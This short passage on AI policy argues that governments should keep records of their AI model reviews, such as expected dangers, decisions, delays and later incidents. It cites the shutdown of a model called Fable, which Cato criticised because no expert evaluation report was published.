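Governments could collect such evidence on AI from the start by recording, for every model they review, the dangers they expected, their decision, the length of any delay and the incidents that followed. The shutdown of Fable shows why these records are necessary. Cato says the government published no report of an expert evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether officials prevented serious harm or shut down a safe model.
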